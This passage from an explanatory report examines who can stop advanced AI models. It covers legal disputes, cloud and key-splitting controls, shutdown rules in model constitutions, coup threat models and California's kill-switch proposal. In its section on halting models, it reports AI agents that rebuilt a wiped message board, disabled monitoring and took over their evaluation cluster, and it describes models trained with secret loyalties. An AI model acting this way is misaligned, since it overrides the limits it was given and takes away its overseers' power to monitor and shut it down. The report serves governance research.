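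The judges also drew different conclusions from the department's willingness to deal with Anthropic. Lin inferred from its eagerness for a deal that it did not really believe Anthropic was dangerous. The majority pointed out that it had kept dealing with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy, and concluded that the advocacy had not provoked it. Both inferences are reasonable, and they are compatible, since Hegseth may have acted because Anthropic refused his terms without believing the company was a saboteur. But Lin had strong evidence that speech mattered too, because Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation.

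The courts disagree most sharply about what Anthropic could do to a model in military use. Lin found that the disputed limits were purely contractual, that Anthropic could neither see the department's use of Claude nor alter a model once it was installed, and that the department tested each new version. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. Katsas instead wrote, in a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a defence system might therefore fail when the military needed it.

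His worry has some basis, since developers do train models to refuse some requests. But there was little evidence that this had caused trouble. The majority cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since resolved them. In the case Lin examined, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the one Anthropic built for national security work.

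The majority's reading could apply far beyond AI. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills, which could count as a threat to the government's access. Henderson warned that a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat. Michael welcomed the ruling because no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

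On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to the rehearing, citing three major pro-government rulings it had reversed since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In California, the government's 60-day deadline to appeal against Lin's judgment passed on 26 October. It is unclear whether the government appealed.

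For now, military contractors still cannot use Claude in their work for the department. Some may stop using it altogether because they cannot easily tell whether the ban covers an accounting tool or a program that has Claude built into it. The surviving designation may therefore have part of the effect Hegseth intended for his wider ban, which Lin struck down.

Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the department as a customer, and the department is replacing a model it thought highly of. Anthropic could afford the loss. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have had to give in within days.

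### Restraining a company and pressing it to loosen its limits

In the Fable dispute, officials wanted a company to be more careful than it thought necessary, while in the War Department dispute they wanted it to be less careful. These two kinds of demand work differently in practice, even when the same government makes both.

A government can more easily make an AI developer restrict its models than make it loosen its limits. Anthropic could comply with the Commerce Department's order by switching the models off, and anyone with an account could see that it had. To loosen its limits, a company has to sign a contract and perhaps retrain a model so that it no longer refuses certain tasks, which takes the cooperation of executives and engineers. Hegseth could cut off Anthropic's business with the military and its contractors, but he still could not get an unrestricted Claude unless Amodei agreed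 or a court allowed the government to compel him.

Officials' mistakes also differ in the harm they cause. If officials wrongly hold back a safe model, the developer loses revenue and customers lose a useful tool. That can be dangerous, since defenders use models like Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in important software, but the restraint can usually be lifted later, as the one on Fable was. If officials wrongly make a developer remove a limit on autonomous weapons, the model may kill people whom a human operator would have spared.

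Either demand would strengthen one side of a divided board. If Anthropic's directors had been split over Fable's safeguards, the Commerce Department's order would have given the cautious directors everything they wanted without a vote. If they had been split over military uses, the threat of losing billions of dollars in sales would have strengthened the directors who preferred to give way. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the others could lawfully have refused if they had enough votes.

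American law gives this distinction little weight. The D.C. Circuit reads section 4713 as covering what a supplier does to its product regardless of motive, so a limit that protects civilians is treated the same as one that protects profits. Export law refers to national security in general terms, which officials can invoke to hold back a dangerous model or to punish a company they dislike. When the Commerce Department suspended Fable and Mythos, Anthropic was in court against another part of the same administration. No public evidence shows that one dispute influenced the other, and the government lifted the suspension while the lawsuits continued. But because the government can halt models without publishing its reasons, it is hard to tell whether it is using that power to extract concessions.

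Anthropic's lawsuit eventually forced the War Department to give its reasons. Lin could then see that the whole justification was a four-page memo, that Michael had written it after Hegseth announced the decision, and that the official required to assess the risk had not done so. Nobody has examined the Commerce Department's reasons in the same way. The AI Act handles this better because the Commission must hear the developer and defend its decision in court, but the Commission would probably need much longer than 18 days to get a dangerous model off the market.

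### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. It is unclear whether the White House has published rules on what the force can do. A president cannot give an official new power over private companies by appointing him, so unless Congress acts, Clayton will have to rely on existing laws.

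Those laws could still give Clayton considerable influence. As director of national intelligence, he oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models qualify for the voluntary review. He could also advise Trump to have the Commerce Department use its export powers again. The voluntary White House accord of September would help him less. If a developer refused to delay a model, Clayton could not order it to comply, but he could ask Lutnick to take the same action against that company that Lutnick took against Anthropic in June.

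## Who can physically stop a model from being trained or run?

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's own staff, not government officials, cut off customers' access. A director, judge or regulator who wants to stop a model nearly always depends on such employees, who have the passwords and normally report to the chief executive. If they refuse, the order has no effect until someone else gets access to the machines.

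Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which requires someone with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust have some institutional control, but neither appears to have technical control of its own.

### What a stop order must reach

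A large training run is a program that can run for months on many thousands of chips. An engineer with administrator rights can end it with a command. The software regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so the company loses only the work done since the last one and can easily restart from there. A lasting halt therefore requires control over the checkpoints as well as the chips.

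Halting a run may also cost Anthropic less than its computing contracts suggest. The company treats its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and customers want more of it than the company has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it on serving customers. If it paused a run, it could presumably rent much of the freed capacity to customers, though it would still lose time against its competitors. But Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its computing power among workloads, so an overseer could not tell from its total computing bill whether training had stopped.

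Internal use is harder to stop completely. Researchers, automated tests and AI agents may all run the same model under different accounts, and an agent can start further programs. During the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI rebuilt a service its agents had been using and wiped their message board. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) recount in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the agents eventually took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee but was speaking for himself, argues that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to brake later.

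Customers who use a model through the developer's own servers are the easiest to cut off, because the developer controls the machines that handle every request. It has less control over copies held by cloud partners. Amazon, for example, sells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to Bedrock's documentation, Amazon copies each model into accounts that its own staff run and the developer cannot enter. This protects the privacy of Amazon's customers, but it also means that a developer such as Anthropic cannot delete those copies itself.

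| Where the model is | Who can switch it off | What directors or overseers could do if management refused |
|---|---|---|
| In training | The company's engineers, or the owner of the data centre | Persuade an engineer, or seek a court order |
| In use inside the company | The company's engineers, once they have found every use | The same, with less certainty that the order has worked |
| On the company's servers, for customers | The engineers who run the service | The same, and any customer can check the result |
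| On a cloud partner's service | The partner, normally at the developer's request | Write to the partner, which may want proof of their authority |
| On a customer's own secure system | The customer | Rely on the contract, or on a government |
| Published weights | Each person who has a copy | Ask websites to stop offering new copies |

The military's version of Claude belongs in the fifth row because Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see or change it once the department had installed it. When a model's weights have been published, nobody has a list of the people to contact.

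Directors could give themselves administrator accounts, but each extra account is one more that a thief could steal, and few directors would know how to use it safely. If management refuses to act, the directors' best hope is a senior engineer who believes them. OpenAI's board failed to get that kind of support in 2023.

### Could a supplier switch off the computers?

The companies that own the data centres physically control the machines. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it suspend an account that threatens security, exposes Amazon to liability or falls behind on payments, and Google and Microsoft have similar terms. These clauses protect the host and its other customers. They don't give the host a role in a dispute between a tenant's board and its chief executive, although a host could probably invoke the security clause if a tenant's agents were attacking other systems.

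Developers as large as Anthropic negotiate their own contracts, whose suspension clauses are mostly private, but some of the termination terms are public. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes the ones that appear in a draft prospectus from September 2026.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion, to July 2033 | Anthropic pays for any shortfall in its use |
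| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion, to May 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Microsoft commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Neither side can cancel unless there is a default |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion, to 2029 | Largely cancelable on 90 days' notice |

The agreement in the last row gives Elon Musk, who controls xAI through SpaceX, unusual power over Anthropic, a competitor. Either party can end the agreement for the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis with 90 days' notice, according to CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, as relayed by Your AI Reference (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that by October Anthropic had expanded these agreements to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion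 a month once all the capacity is running. If Musk ended them, SpaceX would have to replace about $37 billion a year in revenue. Three months is also far too long for an emergency stop, and it gives Anthropic some time to find other machines.

Amazon and Google would have even more to lose. Both have invested in Anthropic, and their cloud marketplaces handled 47% of its sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). They kept about 16 cents of each dollar. A host that cut Anthropic off would lower the value of its stake, leave its customers without Claude, and worry its other tenants. It would also be accused of sabotaging a rival, because both companies sell competing models. When Amazon reportedly found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, it took the problem to the government.

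Anthropic would also suffer if a host cut it off. It uses several suppliers and kinds of chip, so no single host could stop everything, but computing power is scarce and Anthropic couldn't quickly replace a large host. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that suppliers may have its access "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". Curtailment and repricing are the more believable threats, because a host could delay new capacity or charge more for it without ending the relationship or publicly taking sides. Microsoft similarly influenced OpenAI in 2023 without switching anything off.

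### Connecting formal authority to the machines

Engineers could design computers to require an overseer's consent, so that she would not have to rely on management or a supplier to obey her. The simplest method is to require two people to approve a sensitive action. Anthropic introduced two-party authorisation for access to its weights in May 2025, when it tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model. It also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems, which makes it harder to copy something as large as a model unnoticed.

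These measures are in use, but Anthropic designed them to stop thieves and rogue employees. If both approvers work for the chief executive, he can tell them both to approve. The measures would restrain him only if one approver answered to the trust or a safety committee, and if the administrators of the approval system could not change its rules on their own. The same method could require outside approval before any training run above a certain size. An outsider could not sensibly approve every routine transfer, so outside approval would have to be limited to the largest runs and to weights leaving the secure system.

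A log that outsiders can read would also prevent the company from moving weights or restarting a run without anyone else finding out. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before. If someone alters an old entry, all the later fingerprints stop matching, and an overseer who kept a recent one can detect the change. Web browsers already use public logs of this kind to catch fraudulent security certificates, and Apple publishes such a log of the software that runs on its private AI servers.

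Such a log shows only the events that were recorded, so the recording system would have to be out of reach of both the staff and the models, since agents at OpenAI could disable monitoring. The overseer would also need some way to act on what she reads.

Split keys would give her one. A company can encrypt a model's weights so that they are useless without a secret number, the key, and then divide the key among several institutions. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To require any two of three institutions, the company picks a random line

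f(x) = s + ax

where s is the key and a is a random number. It gives the institutions the points f(1), f(2) and f(3). Two points determine a line, so any two institutions can work out s, the value at x = 0. One point fits a different line for every possible key, so one institution alone learns nothing. (Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.) To require k institutions, the company uses a curve of degree k − 1.

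Who wins a dispute depends on how many shares of the decryption key each party holds and how many are needed to run the model. Suppose the company, its trust and an evaluator hold one share each. If any two shares are enough, the company and the evaluator can run the model over the trust's objection, and the trust and the evaluator can run it without the company if they have the encrypted weights and suitable machines. If all three are needed, each party has a veto, and losing one share could lock everyone out.

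The mathematics of splitting a key into shares is well tested. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, has long had seven people around the world hold shares that protect the backup of a master key, and any five can recover it. But a key matters mainly when a machine loads the weights, so an institution that withdraws its share after that does not stop the running model. Specialised hardware could help by releasing the key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software, and by requiring fresh approval at intervals. Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company, published a design for protected systems of this general type in June 2025. It is unclear whether any leading developer has given an outside institution a share of the key to its weights.

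Under proposals for chip licensing, a chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid digital licence, signed by a regulator or another authority. It would need a new licence after a set time or number of calculations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues, proposes putting a secure processor alongside the AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that could enforce rules of this sort. If a company refused to obey, its machines would slow down when the licence ran out. An overseer would no longer have to get anyone to act, because the machines would stop by default.

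This is still largely a research proposal, and developers could go on using older chips for years. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the danger is real, because anyone who stole the signing key might be able to disable computers in many countries at once. The much more modest Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checking the location of exported chips.

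### What companies tell their models about whose orders count

Companies also write rules for the models themselves. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI opened a six-week public comment period on a draft code of conduct for its models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors.

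Anthropic's constitution, the document it uses to train Claude's character and behaviour, contains a similar rule on shutdown. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude generally trusts Anthropic most, then businesses that build products with Claude, then users. If they disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. If someone steals Claude's weights, or a group inside Anthropic tries to bypass those processes, Claude should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down.

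Suppose the trust's directors win a vote to stop using a model inside Anthropic, and Dario Amodei claims the vote was invalid. An engineer who supports him tells Claude to continue its research, and another who supports the directors tells it to stop. Under the constitution, which engineer Claude should follow depends on which side represents the official process. But Claude can see only text and files, and either engineer could supply a convincing memo. A court might need weeks to settle the same question, even with witnesses and the unpublished trust agreement.

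The rule about shutdown is easier to apply because it doesn't require Claude to decide who is right. Claude should not resist if the second engineer shuts it down, even if he had no authority to. But the first engineer can start it again. Claude might refuse to work for him if it had strong evidence that he was bypassing the official process. Otherwise it would probably keep working for him, so in practice the people with access to the machines have the advantage.

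Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by naming the body that prevails in a deadlock and giving it a digital signature that Claude can check. Training Claude to investigate and back the side it finds more legitimate would be riskier, because the model would then be choosing who runs the company. Training it to stay passive avoids that, but a model that stops work whenever someone alleges a coup would be easy to disrupt.

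These rules also depend on training, which makes a behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. Whoever controls the next training run can change the rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a rule requiring a model to accept shutdown does not specify who controls the shutdown mechanism or who decides to use it.

### Could a few insiders seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that if a few people control both the machines and the training, they might use that control to seize power, not just to win a boardroom dispute. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and enough refusals could defeat them. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this protection.

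The leaders of an AI project or a government could build such systems to be openly loyal to them. They could also train in a secret loyalty, which might spread if the models helped build their successors or if an army adopted them. Or they might keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons while everyone else had weaker ones. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers forbid models to assist a coup, have outsiders search for hidden loyalties, and let no single person have unrestricted access to the strongest systems.

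Davidson and his co-authors' argument requires AI far more capable than a good programmer, and a group well ahead of its rivals. If several companies and governments had similar models, the intended victims could use theirs for defence. If AI took over military and official work gradually, a state would have plenty of time to notice. The argument is strongest if AI research itself speeds up sharply, because a lead of a few months could then become a large difference in ability.

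A milder version of the problem could arise inside a company much sooner. OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 because nobody could replace those employees. Mowshowitz, in his commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. As any developer makes progress on this, its executives have less reason to fear a mass resignation, and its board has less hope that engineers will refuse an improper order.

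Two-party approval and split keys would also help against this danger, but chip licensing could make it worse if a single government issued the licences and exempted its own machines. Because the power to stop a model is generally less dangerous than the power to run it, designers could require several institutions to agree before a model runs but let any one of them stop it.

### California's proposed emergency shutdown

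In 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain the ability to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that in September 2026 he ordered a study of the same idea, with recommendations due by 16 November. In the same order, he told officials to speed up implementation of SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on outside verification and AI auditors that he had recently signed.

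*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency, recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The agency consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services before writing it.

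Under California's proposal, the developer would have the first responsibility for containing a dangerous model. The state would step in if the company refused, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which draws on Anadolu Agency, says officials would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The company could ask a judge for a temporary injunction, but the order would apply in the meantime, whereas a model usually stays available while officials and the company argue.

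Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the proposal would require developers to work out with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Models already running on independent outside servers would still be hard to disable, according to the report.

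None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Anthropic welcomed the report in general terms, but the statement CalMatters quotes does not endorse the shutdown power. The Trump administration might challenge a new law in court, as it has threatened to do with other state AI rules.

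California would also depend on other people to carry out its orders. It can direct a company based in San Francisco, but Colossus 1 is in Tennessee, where California officials have no right to enter the building and disconnect the machines. If Anthropic's executives defied an order, the state would need help from the company's engineers, SpaceX or a court. An agreement with the cloud providers, made and tested before any emergency, may therefore be the most useful part of the plan.

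## Should an outsider be able to overrule the board?

California's proposal would let state officials shut down a model over its developer's objections. People who study AI companies disagree about whether anyone outside a company should have this power. Some think the financial interests of investors and employees will pull a company away from its mission unless an outsider can overrule it. Others say that the outsider may do more damage than the company, that only governments should hold the power, or that a binding veto would let less careful competitors take the lead.

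### How money wears down a mission

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments, even when their shareholders support them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains how it happens. Suppose a company that avoids polluting trades at $100 a share, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. A woman with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She might refuse if the decision were hers alone, but with thousands of other shareholders, her choice will almost certainly make no difference. She feels little responsibility for the result, so she sells, and so do the others. Directors who foresee this may start polluting first, to raise the share price and keep the bidder away. Even without a bidder, many directors believe the law obliges them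 to maximise share value.

Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could protect a mission with charter provisions, shares with extra votes, or a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried versions of this. The Harvard chapter argues that they guarded against shareholders, who are few in a start-up, when the main threat came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers whom the company cannot replace and who also own a stake in its future profits. An employee on a fixed salary has reason to prefer a cautious employer, because she could lose her job if a gamble failed. Owning shares can reverse that preference. OpenAI's employees could sell their shares at prices that valued the company at $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion in February 2024.

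Roberto Tallarita, who first applied the idea to AI companies, drew a similar lesson from Sam Altman's dismissal and return. Board Agenda reported in December 2023 that he wanted companies with a serious social purpose to constrain both their investors and their executives. He added that no corporate planner had yet found a fully reliable way to stop the drift.

This is a good argument for having an overseer with no shares, but a weaker one for giving her a veto, because OpenAI's directors had full formal authority in 2023 and the superstakeholders still defeated them. Perhaps for that reason, neither Tallarita nor the Harvard chapter proposes a private veto, and both end by calling on the government. Carter (2026) comes closer in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, proposing a special type of Delaware corporation for AI developers, modelled on German companies, with one board for management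 and another for technical oversight. Models would have to pass checkpoints during development. A statute would be harder to bargain away than a charter, but engineers could still resign, and a developer could incorporate in another state.

### The case against guardians

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) worry that trusts and safety committees will be too powerful. They accept the usual complaint that these bodies can be too weak, but it worries them less. Their main concern is "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors and can override investors. Nobody can dismiss these guardians for doing the job badly, and a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure, so nobody can reward them for doing it well. In the worst result, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", the guardians harm investors and also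 bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

They know of only three companies where such guardians have a mission that conflicts sharply with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Foundations also control Hershey, the chocolate maker, and Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, but those foundations need profits to fund a school and medical research, respectively, so they want much the same thing as other shareholders.

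The paper's main evidence comes from an ice cream company, but OpenAI in 2023 is one of its two examples of "double trouble." It argues that the directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety and nearly wiped out the investors, yet Altman ended up back in charge, and Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and other safety-minded researchers eventually left.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and became known for their progressive politics. By 1999 the company's shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought it after agreeing to an unusual division of power. Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finances and operations. A board of 11 would protect the social mission and the "essential integrity of the brand", and could block uses of the trademark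 that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever filled two of the seats. The nine independent directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another.

For two decades, Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disputes mostly private. The board later said that in 2008 it had saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, by telling Unilever that closing it would violate Ben & Jerry's mission.

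A dispute about Israel ended the peace. Avi Zinger, a businessman, had made and sold the ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s, and also sold it in territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. Activists began pressing the board to stop those sales around 2014. Anuradha Mittal became its chair in 2018, and in July 2020 the board resolved to end sales in Israeli settlements.

On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the occupied territories and would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. It also said that it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had ordered that sentence against the board's wishes. The board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position and that Unilever had broken the acquisition agreement. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli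 law forbids a business to refuse customers because of where they live, so the company could probably leave the settlements only by leaving Israel altogether.

Unilever suffered most of the backlash. At least six American states decided to sell their pension funds' shares in it, including New York, which held $111 million. Zinger sued both companies, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by permanently giving him everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors, who had set out to end the sales, no longer had a licence they could withhold from him.

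The board sued Unilever the following month. Under a settlement that December, Unilever promised to buy almonds from Palestinian growers and to give $5 million over two years to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator ruled that it had acted reasonably. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and silencing its statements about Israel, which Unilever denied. In June 2025 Unilever also stopped giving the Ben & Jerry's Foundation about $5 million a year, saying that the trustees were resisting an audit.

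By the end of 2025 Unilever had spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees. Magnum accused Mittal of "serious misconduct", according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry’s board* (2026). Cohen said Magnum was dismantling the board while claiming to make it fit for the future. Magnum has said it will appoint a new independent chair, who will choose new directors. In early 2026 the former directors asked to add the term limit and the code to their lawsuit, which was still going on that May.

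### Did the board have too much power, or too little?

Fried and Reiter probably overstate how much the board hurt Unilever. They point out that its market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement and that its chief executive later left. But Unilever released disappointing results that week, and the news report they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. The article they cite on the chief executive's departure mentions a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

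The failed mission, the other half of double trouble, has a different explanation. Unilever appointed the chief executive, whose staff ran the website, and it transferred the Israeli business without the board's agreement. The directors had enough power to start the dispute but could not block the transfer. If they had blocked it, Zinger's licence would have expired and they would have got what they wanted, at Unilever's expense. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, therefore treats Ben & Jerry's as a warning about parent companies that nobody can check. Hart and Zingales could also cite the case in support of their view, since the owner with the money prevailed.

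### Is an ice cream brand a fair comparison?

The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is more apt on mandate than it first appears. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside the board's job. The founding documents listed 11 priorities, such as sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone given to cows, and called the mission "nonpartisan". In 2000 Ben & Jerry's had also agreed to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel. If directors can stray that far from a written list, a body charged with making AI benefit all of humanity could justify almost any decision. A narrower mandate, such as judging whether a model gives real help with biological weapons, would leave much less room to stray.

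The two cases differ more in expertise. The ice cream directors took a side in a political conflict on which people with the same facts disagree, and no test could have shown them to be wrong. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, can examine a model's test results and have others repeat the tests. His expertise helps less in estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and specialists disagree widely about that probability.

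The biggest difference between the Ben & Jerry's board and an AI safety committee is the stakes. If the Ben & Jerry's board had done nothing, Zinger would have gone on selling ice cream as he had for thirty years. If a safety committee does nothing about a truly dangerous model, people may die, so it is worth tolerating more mistaken stops. Fried and Reiter partly concede this. They accept that AI, unlike ice cream, could pose a major threat to humanity. They also say they don't know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society, and much of their advice is for investors.

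They expect that Anthropic's investors would not use their power to remove the trustees if humanity were really at risk. Hart and Zingales give a reason to doubt this, which is that a shareholder whose vote hardly counts may feel as little responsibility for removing a trustee as for selling shares to a polluter.

Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's present guardians to do what the board did in 2023 any time soon, because the people who chose them presumably wanted different behaviour. They are more worried about the guardians' successors. Nobody who set up the Ben & Jerry's board in 2000 could have predicted what it would do 21 years later.

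### Leaving it to governments

In May 2024 Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who had dismissed Altman, wrote in The Economist that without external oversight, self-regulation would "end up unenforceable", especially under the pressure of such large profits. They welcomed companies' own efforts but concluded, as quoted in Time, that "Governments must play an active role". Their view carries weight because few directors have had more formal authority over an AI company.

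A stronger version of their argument is that only public law can legitimately impose a stop. The public cannot vote out trustees who choose their own successors, or take them to court, even if those trustees are wise. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that he knew of no way for the public to enforce the company's mission. He called its status as a public benefit corporation "a flexibility, not a mandate". A law also binds every developer in the country, not just one, as a trust does. Tallarita compares AI to nuclear proliferation and biological hazards, for which governments already use extraordinary controls. He thinks good corporate governance can help only during a transition, because it would be too late for a board to "pull the plug" once an AI system was out of control.

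The main objection to public control is that governments also make mistakes and have interests of their own. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War wanted fewer limits on a model. Supporters of public control can answer that officials who give a bad order may have to defend it before a judge, while the public cannot require a trustee to do the same, but this protection takes time. Fried and Reiter add that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so fast, which is one reason they see some value in guardians inside a company. Until a law gives someone the power to stop a model, a country that relied on public authority alone would have nobody with the right to do so.

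### Leaving it to the people who build the models

Company leaders have seldom argued explicitly that outsiders should have no veto. They mostly imply it when they explain why they would not pause alone, as Jared Kaplan did in defending Anthropic's revised safety policy. Executives and senior researchers watch a model throughout its training, while a trustee sees a summary. If she stops a model by mistake, customers and engineers can go to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Fried and Reiter, who are not defending the companies, agree that guardians at one or two firms would achieve little, because "unguarded" firms would rush to take up whatever the others gave up.

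Company leaders know more than an overseer, but they can share test results and let the overseer make the final decision. Leaders also have more to gain from releasing a model early. Israel told Time that having the best model on the market sooner brings "a very clear economic advantage", and that this is at least theoretically in tension with longer safety testing. Dario Amodei told the magazine that markets do not handle every risk well, and gave AI models' autonomy as an example. Anthropic's executives therefore accept much of the case for an outside check.

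Tallarita adds that specialists can be too alike. He recommends more "cognitive distance" on boards, meaning a wider gap between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks. He thinks the board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of it because it contained so many AI experts, and that the business people who replaced them may also have had too little.

### How often must an overseer be right?

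A simple calculation shows how much depends on competitors. Let C be the cost of stopping a model, H the harm a truly dangerous model would do, and r the chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway. A policy of obeying the overseer pays for itself if the share of her stops that are correct is at least

C / ((1 − r) × H)

Suppose a stop costs $10 billion and a dangerous model would do $1 trillion of damage. Both figures are invented.

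| Chance that a rival causes the same harm anyway | Share of stops that must be correct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

An overseer can be wrong most of the time and still be worth obeying, unless rivals are almost certain to do the same damage. If the harm were only $20 billion, she would have to be right at least half the time even with no rivals, so the case for a veto is much stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary product faults. The calculation overstates the case for obeying her in one respect, because it leaves out the possibility that a stop gives the lead to a more reckless company, which would add to C.

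Whether rivals' actions matter depends on the kind of danger. If a competitor already sells a model that gives the same help with biological weapons, holding back a second one achieves little. But stopping OpenAI's hacking tests in June 2026 would have spared Hugging Face regardless of what Google or xAI was doing, because the danger came from OpenAI's own agents.

Nobody has a reliable error rate to put into the formula. The Ben & Jerry's board had one public rupture in its first 21 years. OpenAI's safety committee has asked for two delays, and there is no public evidence about whether they were necessary. More cases may not help much. A mistaken release can cause damage that everyone sees, but when a release is stopped, outsiders can't tell whether it would have caused any.

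### Capture, and mistakes that last

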